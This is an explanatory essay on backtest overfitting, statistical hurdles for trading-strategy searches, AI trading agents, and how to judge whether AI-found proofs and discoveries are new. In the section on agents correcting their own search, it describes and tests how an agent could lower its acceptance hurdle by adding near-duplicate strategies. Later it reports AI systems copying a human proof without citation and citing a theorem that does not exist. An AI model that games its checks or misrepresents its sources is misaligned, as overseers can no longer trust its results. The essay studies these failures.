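Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which they calculate from its excess return, meaning what it earns beyond a safe investment such as US government bills:

Sharpe ratio = (average excess return ÷ standard deviation) × √(number of returns per year)

A strategy that beats government bills by 8 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

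A backtest gives only an estimate of this ratio. If a strategy has no skill, its true ratio is 0, but estimates from one year of data vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. With y years of data, the standard deviation falls to 1/√y. Bailey and colleagues use a standard approximation for the best result among N independent strategies with no skill, measured in these standard deviations:

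expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 100 strategies, Z(0.99) is 2.33 and Z(0.9963) is 2.68, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53.

| Independent trials | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
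|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The last column is the square of the ratio between the expected best and the target Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. They advise a researcher with five years of data to try no more than 45 strategies, because otherwise a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is "almost guaranteed". That phrase is a little strong, since on their own assumptions the chance that at least one of 45 useless strategies has a ratio above 1 is about 44%. Even so, a researcher who finds such a strategy after 45 tries has learned very little.

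They also tried this on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, which had no real monthly pattern. They searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test, which treated it as the only rule tried, put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

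### Raising the bar for a search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by comparing the winner with the best score that luck would be expected to produce instead of with zero:

hurdle = standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios × expected best of N trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the winner's true ratio is above this hurdle. It also adjusts for the length of the record and for returns that don't follow a normal curve, such as many small gains and an occasional huge loss. According to an article from CAIA, an association for investment professionals, the method is rather cumbersome because it needs so many inputs.

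Suppose a researcher tries 100 strategies on five years of data. The strategies' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the best is 1.5. If the best strategy had been the only one tried, the researcher could be more than 99.9% confident that it had some skill. But with 100 trials, the best ratio expected from luck alone is 0.45 × 2.53, or about 1.14, and the researcher can be only about 79% confident that the strategy's true ratio is higher than that. To reach 95% confidence, the best strategy would need a ratio of nearly 1.9.

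The economist Halbert White published a different solution in 2000, called the Reality Check. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes account of every strategy the researcher examined. A program makes many artificial histories by resampling the real one, adjusts the strategies so that none has an advantage, and records the best score in each history. If the best strategy's score on the real history beats 95% of those scores, luck is an unlikely explanation. The program resamples all the strategies together, so near-identical ones still move together and ten copies of a rule don't count as ten separate trials.

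In 2016, Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed a simpler rule for researchers who claim to have found a new predictor of share returns. Such claims usually rest on a t-statistic, the measured effect divided by its standard error. For a trading strategy, this is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The conventional threshold is 2.0, which a useless predictor passes about 5% of the time. Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommended 3.0 because researchers had already tested hundreds of predictors. Of 300 useless predictors, about 14 would pass 2.0 but only about one would pass 3.0.

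CFA Institute (2016) describes a related calculation of the lowest average monthly return a strategy must earn to be credible. One input is the assumed number of tests, which an outsider usually has to guess.

### Splitting the history many ways

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, who developed the minimum backtest length, also developed a method that uses the full record of every trial. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) gives a way to estimate how often the strategy that did best on one half of the data does worse than the median strategy on the other half. The method has five steps.

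1. Put the daily profits and losses in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each strategy.
2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of time, such as 16.
3. Choose eight blocks for picking a strategy and keep the other eight for testing it. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the first eight blocks, then rank it against all the others in the remaining eight.
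5. Work out how often it ranks below the median. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If picking the best rule is no better than picking at random, the probability of overfitting should be around 50%. It was 55% for the monthly rules tested on random prices. The researchers then added a real monthly effect to the prices and searched again. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%, so the method could distinguish two backtests that looked fairly similar. However, the researchers suggest rejecting anything above 5%, and an investor who used that threshold would have rejected the real effect too.

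The method works only if the researcher includes every strategy tried, since leaving out the failures makes the probability look lower than it is. It can also give a high probability when all the strategies are good, because their ranking is then mostly luck. It can't detect leakage or unrealistic trading costs, because it uses the profits in the table without checking them.

Bailey and colleagues warn against using the probability of backtest overfitting to guide the search for a strategy. A program designed to lower this probability would eventually find strategies that scored well on it by luck, and the measure itself would then need a correction.

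### What happened after the backtests

Markets keep producing new data, so researchers can check how a strategy performs after it is picked. McLean and Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Zheng (2026) reports in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* that returns were 26% lower after the end of the original data and 58% lower after publication. At those rates, a predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

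Few investors could have copied a predictor before its publication, so overfitting probably caused much of the first drop. The further drop may come mostly from investors who read the papers and traded on them. If so, overfitting explains less than half of the total drop.

Hou and colleagues found weaker support for the literature when they re-ran 452 published patterns in share returns. Of these, 65% failed to reach even a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78, a hurdle that allows for multiple tests. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a group of predictors can earn a positive return on average even if most of them are too weak to pass a test individually.

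Wiecki and colleagues studied strategies that users had submitted to Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing trading programs. According to Yin and colleagues, the strategies' Sharpe ratios in backtests predicted their live returns poorly. Overfitting may not be the only reason, as markets may also have changed.

A fund can overfit even if it starts with a sound idea. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), Rej, Seager and Bouchaud of the investment firm Capital Fund Management describe a researcher whose strategy falls short of the firm's threshold. The researcher keeps adjusting it, always with a plausible reason, until it passes. In their model, the backtest then overstates performance by a factor of about two for typical strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. The model pessimistically assumes that adjustments never really help, but they say the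 result matches their experience.

Corrected scores don't necessarily predict success. Zheng cites *MinervaScore* (2026), which combined several of these statistics into one grade and calibrated it on 359,062 backtests. In a test on real markets, the grade had no significant relationship with later performance (a correlation of 0.013).

### What a model inherits from other people's searches

All these corrections depend on knowing what was tried, and language models make that harder to find out. A model's training text includes many finance papers, and researchers tend to publish the strategies that worked. Suppose a user asks for a trading idea and the model suggests buying shares that have risen over the past year. The user tests the idea once on historical prices and gets a high Sharpe ratio. But other people found this strategy by searching much the same prices, and it reached the model's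 training text because it did well. The user's single test therefore follows a search that may have included thousands of unrecorded trials.

A successful backtest then shows mainly that the user's code works. It adds little evidence for the strategy, just as a second source adds little if it copied the first.

Preventing leakage doesn't solve this. The training text of a historical model with a 1990 cutoff contains no share prices from 1995, but it may include papers whose authors chose their strategies using prices from 1970 to 1989. Testing the model's proposed strategies on those years would then reuse the prices behind the authors' choices. To be sure that the test prices played no part in those choices, an evaluator needs prices from after the training cutoff.

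Collecting enough of those prices takes many years. Rej and colleagues calculate that it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is better than noise. Even reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about 16 years, by which time the model that proposed the strategy would be long out of use.

The same thing can happen in biology. If a model proposes that a gene predicts survival in a public cancer dataset, it may have learned of the link from a paper based on a search of thousands of genes in that dataset. An agent that analyses the file correctly will find the link again, and its answer will change if someone reverses the data. The answer will therefore count as evidence-grounded, even though the link may be a coincidence in that group of patients.

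### Can an agent correct its own search?

Developers now build agents that propose, backtest and revise trading strategies. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies of trading agents. Only 50 reported using a test period that came after the training period, and only 47 reported their assumptions about trading costs.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested whether such an agent could apply the correction while still searching. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each proposed about 100 strategies per run, mostly for 453 US shares, using prices from 2017 to 2021. In 37 runs, the software recalculated the hurdle described above after every trial and accepted a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio was higher. It accepted nothing in 36 of those runs. In 16 runs without the hurdle, the agent reported a strategy every time.

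Gençay then checked the selected strategies on later prices, from 2022 to 2025 for the US shares. None did significantly better than zero, including the one that had passed the hurdle. The models' training text may have covered part of that period, but such leakage would have helped the strategies. The test could still have missed modest skill, because the margin of error on a typical Sharpe ratio was about ±0.9.

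Keeping the hurdle up to date also saved money. Gençay had the search stop once the hurdle had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The search then ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

An agent can also lower the hurdle by adding mediocre strategies with similar scores, because the hurdle depends on how much the trials' scores vary. Suppose 100 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected best of 100 trials is 2.53 standard deviations, so the hurdle is 0.5 × 2.53, or 1.27. The agent then tests another 100 slight variations that all score close to the average. The expected best rises to 2.77 standard deviations, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35, so the hurdle drops to 0.98. A strategy with a ratio of 1.1 would then pass, although it would have failed before the extra trials.

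Gençay confirmed this by adding 30 near-average strategies to 12 recorded searches, which lowered the hurdle by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation reduced the drop to 0.05, and never letting the hurdle fall prevented it. It isn't clear whether agents would exploit the weakness without being told to. When GPT-4.1 could see the hurdle, 69% of its strategies were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it couldn't, but each figure is a median of only three runs.

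Gençay's market data may have contained no profitable strategy, so the experiment can't show how often the hurdle would reject a profitable one. Zheng tested this with simulated strategies and no AI agent. In each run, 5 of the 40 strategies had a real advantage. One method always adopted the strategy with the best past score. The other adopted the best strategy that passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and adopted nothing if none passed.

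| Real advantage per year | False choices when always adopting the best | How often the strict method adopted anything | False choices among those adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 20% | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 40% | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 81% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a real advantage of 20% a year, always adopting the best strategy would give about 303 real strategies and 97 false ones in 400 runs. The strict method would give about 19 real ones and no false ones. An investor who could lose a lot of money on a bad strategy might prefer the strict method, but a scientist looking for ideas that are easy to test probably wouldn't. In the top row, 40% of the strict method's adoptions were false, though there were only about seven of them. This doesn't fit Zheng's conclusion that strict tests eliminate false discoveries when the advantage is weak.

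A strict test can also reject everything because of a mistake in its design. Zheng's tests at first used each strategy's total return instead of its return relative to the market. The market's swings hid the differences between strategies, so the tests rejected even strategies with a strong real advantage. After the correction, when the advantage was strong, the tests picked a strategy that had it 98% of the time. An agent that reports "no discovery" could have the same fault, so its developers should plant a real effect in the data and check that the agent can find it.

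### Making a holdout last

The usual protection against overfitting is a holdout, data that the researcher sets aside and uses only to test the final choice. But if a researcher tests 100 strategies on the holdout and keeps the best, the holdout has become part of the search. Bailey and colleagues add that experienced researchers already know how markets behaved in the holdout period, and may design strategies to suit it without intending to.

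Computer scientists have found ways to keep a holdout useful for more tests by limiting what each test reveals. In the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, a program compares a strategy's score on the open data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the score on the open data. If they differ by more than a set amount, the researcher sees the holdout score with random noise added. The researcher therefore learns about the holdout mainly when a result fails to carry over to it, and the program allows only a limited number of such failures.

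Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, also in 2015, for competitions in which entrants submit many programs and watch a public ranking. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set amount. If the best score is 0.80 and the required gain is 0.10, a program that scores 0.85 gets the same response as one that scores 0.50. This keeps entrants from climbing the ranking through a series of tiny, accidental improvements.

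Gençay adapted the Ladder by telling the agent only whether a strategy had beaten the previous best Sharpe ratio by at least 0.10. All three runs with this restriction ended without an accepted strategy, but so did nearly all the other runs, so they don't show whether the restriction helped.

In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) let their trading agents see results from one test period while revising their strategies, but keep a final holdout that no agent or selection rule may use. Of the eight methods compared on that holdout, only theirs had a positive median return, but all eight medians trailed the market benchmark.

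These methods control what a researcher or agent learns from testing on the holdout, but not what a model already learned about the holdout period during training.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The finance formulas assume that trials are independent, which they rarely are. The best of the 8,800 monthly rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years, which is what the formula predicts for roughly 100 independent trials, presumably because many of the rules differed by only a day or two. By one of Gençay's measures, 100 strategies from an agent behaved like six to eight independent ones. The expected best of 100 independent trials is 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.39 for seven. Counting every trial may therefore set the hurdle too high and discard real effects. But if the hurdle were based on the estimated number of independent trials,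 an agent could lower it by adding near-copies of its strategies.

Trials are even harder to define in other kinds of research. An agent studying a disease may drop a group of patients, change a definition or try another statistical test, and each choice gives it another chance of a striking result. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. But the agent may make these choices without completing the analysis for each version, which leaves no list of scores to correct.

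Many research results also can't be split up like a series of returns. An evaluator can cut ten years of profits into blocks and compare strategies on each half of the blocks, but can't do that with a proof or a protein structure. They could split a clinical trial's patients into groups, though each group might be too small to show anything.

Markets are also unusually noisy, and many scientific effects are much stronger than a trading strategy's advantage. If a biologist compares B cells with other cells on 20,000 genes unrelated to B cells, the largest difference expected by chance is less than 4.5 standard errors from zero. With data on thousands of cells, the difference for CD19, a gene typically active in B cells, can be far larger, so it would remain significant after correcting for every gene tested. The correction matters most for weak effects, such as a gene that slightly raises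 the risk of a common disease.

Scientists can also often get new data without waiting years. A trader has only one history of share prices, but a biologist who suspects that a result came from a lucky search can collect blood from new patients and test that one result again. Nobody then needs to know how many trials came before, as long as the biologist chose the result before seeing the new data.

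## How can one tell whether an AI's proof or discovery is new?

Other people can check the steps of a mathematical proof, so it needs neither new data nor a count of failed attempts. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. The conjecture, open since 1939, implies that polynomial maps of a certain kind never send two different points to the same place. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that a few seconds of algebra are enough to check the counterexample. The counterexample would be just as valid if Claude had copied it from a forgotten thesis.

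Proof-checking programs such as Lean can verify proofs that are too long for people to read. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that such a program confirms only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether the statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new.

Mathematicians care whether a result is new because they credit whoever found it first, while evaluators want to know whether a model can solve problems or only find existing solutions. A model that proves a theorem without having seen the published proof gets no credit for the theorem, but it has shown that it can solve the problem. The same idea is behind testing whether historical models, trained only on text from before relativity, can derive the theory.

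### Problems with unpublished answers

Current models are good at searching the literature and translating a question from one form to another, so a model that gives a correct proof may have either worked it out or found it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by using questions whose answers mathematicians had found in their own research but not yet put online. In February 2026 the organisers released ten of these questions and let anyone try them for a week. OpenAI solved about five, but OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. The organisers could not check how much people had helped.

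For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems, except through a service that kept no copy of the conversation. In a preliminary round, the organisers gave several models 30 minutes on each candidate problem. They dropped two candidates, one because a model reduced it at once to a published result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

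Four systems then had 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human help, though they could download papers. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

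| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Technical faults cost ProofCouncil its answer to one problem and disrupted Momus's run.

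A pass showed that a solution was correct, but not that it was original. The organisers told referees not to mark a correct solution below "minor revisions", no matter how bad its citations were. Referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the solutions. In one failed attempt, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem.

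Newer systems do better. In the third batch, in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and an updated ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems and the scoring had changed, so the results don't measure progress exactly.

Chandra and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in physics with *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions. A model that had seen those solutions would probably have repeated their errors, so these cases are good evidence that it did the calculations itself.

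Experts need a lot of time to write such problems, and each set can't be reused once its answers are public. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes LemmaBench and arXivMath, which take their problems from recent papers instead. That makes it easier to collect many problems, but the answers are already online.

### A new argument and a borrowed one

An unpublished problem can still be close to a published one. Two problems from First Proof's second batch show how much this matters.

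Problem 5 was about a heat equation with random disturbances and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero. The question was whether its long-run behaviour could settle into more than one stable pattern. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that it couldn't. ProofCouncil also proved this, but it used a recent technique, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way from the human proof and established a stronger result along the way. All three referees judged the solution essentially flawless, and the editors called it novel.

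Specialists read the AI's proof and recognised no source for it beyond the standard tools. That is better evidence that the proof is new than its difference from the human one alone, since a different proof could still come from some other paper. The other three systems failed on the same problem, so the answer probably wasn't easy to look up.

Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had solved in a 2025 paper. He proved there that a strip of paper 1 unit wide must be longer than √3 units, about 1.73, to form a Möbius band that doesn't pass through itself. Problem 2 used triangles that can stretch and shrink, so his theorem didn't apply directly. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his solution could probably solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. He added that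 he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and reused his term "T-patterns" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject, but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him, but only as background to a different part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would have treated such a submission from a human as plagiarism.

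The shared labels are better evidence of copying than the shared strategy. People who prove a theorem independently may well find the same main idea, because there may be few ways to prove it, but they rarely choose the same labels throughout. Some of the letters may be natural abbreviations, so the line-by-line resemblance is stronger evidence than the matching letters. The text doesn't show whether the systems reproduced Schwartz's paper from training or downloaded it, though the published logs might.

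Translating the proof still took some skill, since no model had managed it in the preliminary tests. Problem 2 therefore shows that the systems can adapt a known argument to a new setting, which is much of what mathematicians do, but it gives little evidence about whether they could have found the argument themselves.

Referees can't always tell whether a system has borrowed an argument. Two solutions to Problem 1, on the symmetries of infinite structures, resembled published work by Dan Turetsky without citing it. A referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had been exposed to the work, partly because the problem and the title of Turetsky's paper share keywords.

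On Problem 9, by contrast, three systems found correct formulas that differed from the human one and from each other, so they can't all have copied the same answer.

### The Erdős record

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems across more than 1,500 papers. Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. In October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open", which means only that nobody has reported a solution to the site.

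That month Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. It had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted his post. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke more accurately wrote that GPT-5 had located earlier solutions and made partial progress on ten other problems.

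The mathematician Terence Tao started a public record of AI's contributions to the list. It sorts solutions into those that seem new, those that build on published work, and those that someone had already published. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

Google DeepMind ran its own system on 700 of the problems marked open. Jiang and colleagues report that the study addressed 13 of them. Five had seemingly new solutions, and eight already had solutions in the literature, according to their account. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts only four autonomous solutions in the same study.

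A model can also write a full proof for a problem that someone has already solved. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, including number 397, which turned out to have been a question in a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have remembered a solution or worked one out, and the proof is correct either way.

Erdős Problem 728 is the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as solved by AI alone. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) compares the proof with earlier work. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n while a! × b! still divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, showed that for any chosen multiple of log n, a + b can exceed n by about that amount for infinitely many n.

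The proof turns the question into one about the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides this number equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, adding 3 to itself in binary (11 + 11 = 110) takes two carries, and the number of ways to choose three objects from six is 20, which is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. The systems proved that some values of m produce enough carries for every prime that matters.

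Carl Pomerance had already used Kummer's theorem in this way, but only for one factor at a fixed distance from n. The AI's proof covers a run of factors that gets longer as n grows. After reading an early account of the proof, Pomerance extended his own method and got similar results. So the solution is new but close to what an expert already had. Tao largely agreed, and added that in most earlier cases someone later found a solution in the literature.

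### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a search finds no earlier solution, the result is more likely to be new, and a better search raises that likelihood further. Suppose 60% of the obscure problems an AI answers already have a published solution, about the share in the DeepMind study, and a search finds four out of five of those solutions. Out of every 100 problems, 40 have no published solution and 12 have one that the search missed. So when the search finds nothing, there is still a 23% chance (12 out of 52) that the result is old.

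Porto built a program, AViD Journal, to automate the search. It translates each theorem in a paper into Lean and looks for it in Lean's main library, then in two indexes that hold about 17 million statements from preprints, journals and textbooks. It discards anything published after the paper, and a language model judges whether the remaining candidates mean the same thing as the theorem. The program also tests whether Lean's automatic methods can prove the theorem, which would make it trivial.

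To compare two proofs, it can list the earlier results that each one uses and calculate:

distance = 1 − (results used by both proofs ÷ results used by either proof)

If one proof uses eight results, another uses six, and they share four, they use ten between them and the distance is 0.6. Porto didn't apply this step to real papers, because the program had translated their theorems but not their proofs.

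When he ran it on papers whose authors had withdrawn them as duplicates, the main obstacle was that the earlier results were often older than online preprints and weren't in either index. An index of formally stated theorems could also easily miss a passing remark, such as the one in a 1981 paper where Gemini found the solution to an Erdős problem. Some of the Lean translations compiled but didn't match the original theorem, so the program could search for the wrong statement.

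All of this covers published text. Even a perfect index wouldn't include a colleague's draft or a conversation with a chatbot.

### Can anyone refute a claim of discovery?

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) argues that claims about AI reasoning aren't yet scientific by the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which requires that evidence could refute a scientific claim. When a company says its model reasoned its way to a result, outsiders can't search the training data for that result, or see how much the user contributed and how many attempts failed. They often can't repeat the experiment either, because companies keep updating their models.

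For any discovery credited to an AI, Mossel would therefore require public access to the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full transcript of prompts and answers. He also describes how a false claim can arise without anyone lying, when the model reports that it couldn't find the result in the literature and the user then announces it as new.

The argument is strongest for obscure results like Erdős problem 397. But one earlier publication is enough to refute a claim that a result is new, even without any of the four items, as happened with Weil's claim. A claim that the model used no unidentified source is harder to refute.

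Since Mossel wrote in June 2026, AI has helped solve some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came in July, and in November he proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Liu puts the Lean version of that proof at about 17 million lines. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis since 1859, and an earlier published proof would have been famous. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that one existed unnoticed, and a 99% chance that the attention since November would have uncovered it if it did. The chance that an earlier proof exists and is still undiscovered is then about 1 in 100,000.

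A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, so even without seeing any training data, we can practically rule out that it recited a complete published solution for these results. Mossel's demand for open data is too strict as a general condition for believing in a discovery.

His other demands still matter. Alpöge worked on both results with Claude, and only a transcript could show who supplied which ideas. A record of failed attempts affects what one can infer from a proof about a model's ability, though not whether the proof is correct. OpenAI gave part of such a record in October, when it released 722 manuscripts and said they came from about 4,000 attempted problems.

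Proofs of famous problems can also rest on other people's unpublished ideas. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all checked in Lean. According to Liu, some specialists suggested that the solutions may have relied on important ideas they hadn't yet published.

### Navier–Stokes and private prompts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

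Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on the closely related Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. By 15 August they had a proof of blowup with a smooth force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's result also involved a force, he called it "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He asked whether his Codex prompts had reached the model. By his account, reported in Scientific American, OpenAI told him the model had no access to them but didn't answer his question about training.

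OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it didn't look at the pair's user data. Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* reports that OpenAI also says Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months can't have influenced the model. But *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes OpenAI as also saying it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. These statements are consistent if that data came from before July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the two approaches look different now that both are public.

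Both sides may have drawn on the same published source. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that uses a force, and Buckmaster credits them with the ideas that made his own work possible. A model could have got the approach from their papers rather than from anyone's prompts. The shared approach is therefore weaker evidence of copying than Schwartz's labels were.

The rumour may also have helped. Knowing that someone else has solved a problem is a reason to put enormous resources into it, and a person who had heard which version they solved could have told the agents to try it. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help show whether anyone did. The prompts wouldn't show what the model had learned in training. Mossel's remedy of publishing the training data could expose the private conversations that Buckmaster wanted to protect, but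 an independent auditor could search the data without publishing it.

The organisers of First Proof noticed the same risk in February. They turned off data sharing for their preliminary tests, but noted that OpenAI's terms allowed the company to keep de-identified chats for longer than the usual 30 days. Contributors to the second batch used a service that kept no data.

### The CRISPR-like enzymes

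The other dispute is about biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

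Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them (2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

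Two groups searching the same public DNA databases can easily find the same enzymes independently, so a match between their findings is weak evidence that information passed from one group to the other. The evidence would be stronger if their work also shared something unusual, such as an odd search threshold or a mistake in a sequence.

If Mestre is right about human guidance, the evidence would be in the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents, not in the training data. A scientist who told the agents which family of enzymes to examine would have supplied much of the discovery, even if Claude had never seen the Copenhagen team's work.

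## How far can these tests judge research that an AI reports?

Most research that an AI reports has neither a proof that others can check nor a DNA sequence they can look up. A typical claim is that one way of training a language model works better than another. An evaluator may have to judge a forecast of an experiment's result, a finished paper, or an untested idea. Most studies of this problem use AI research, because its experiments run on computers and often finish within hours.

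### Predicting which idea will work

A model that predicts a result before anyone has obtained it can't be repeating a publication. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such predictions, built from conference papers. Each question gives a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asks which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search papers from before June 2024, the model's stated cutoff. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the fine-tuning, it got about half right.

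On 45 of the pairs, all about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). The experts took only about nine minutes per pair. The best expert on each topic did nearly as well (60%), although the researchers picked those experts by their scores on the same questions.

The test excludes memory less well than it seems to, because only one idea in each pair had to be newer than the model's stated cutoff. GPT-4.1's training text may have covered the other idea in detail, including its results on the same benchmarks. If those results were weak, guessing that the new idea is better would probably be right. Using the model's release date as the cutoff would have excluded every idea published before April 2025.

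A model could also score well by picking whichever idea sounded newer, since papers usually report that their own method wins. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the system's success, but probably not most of it.

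Wen and colleagues' cleanest test used 35 ideas that had never appeared online. Other researchers had carried out the experiments, at an average of 103 hours per idea. Removing ties left 33 pairs, each an idea and the standard method it was meant to beat. The system picked the better one in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 78%, which includes 50%, so the result could be luck. If most of the new ideas failed, a program that always chose the standard method would also have scored above 50%. A larger sample would settle whether the result was luck, but testing these 35 ideas alone took about 3,600 hours.

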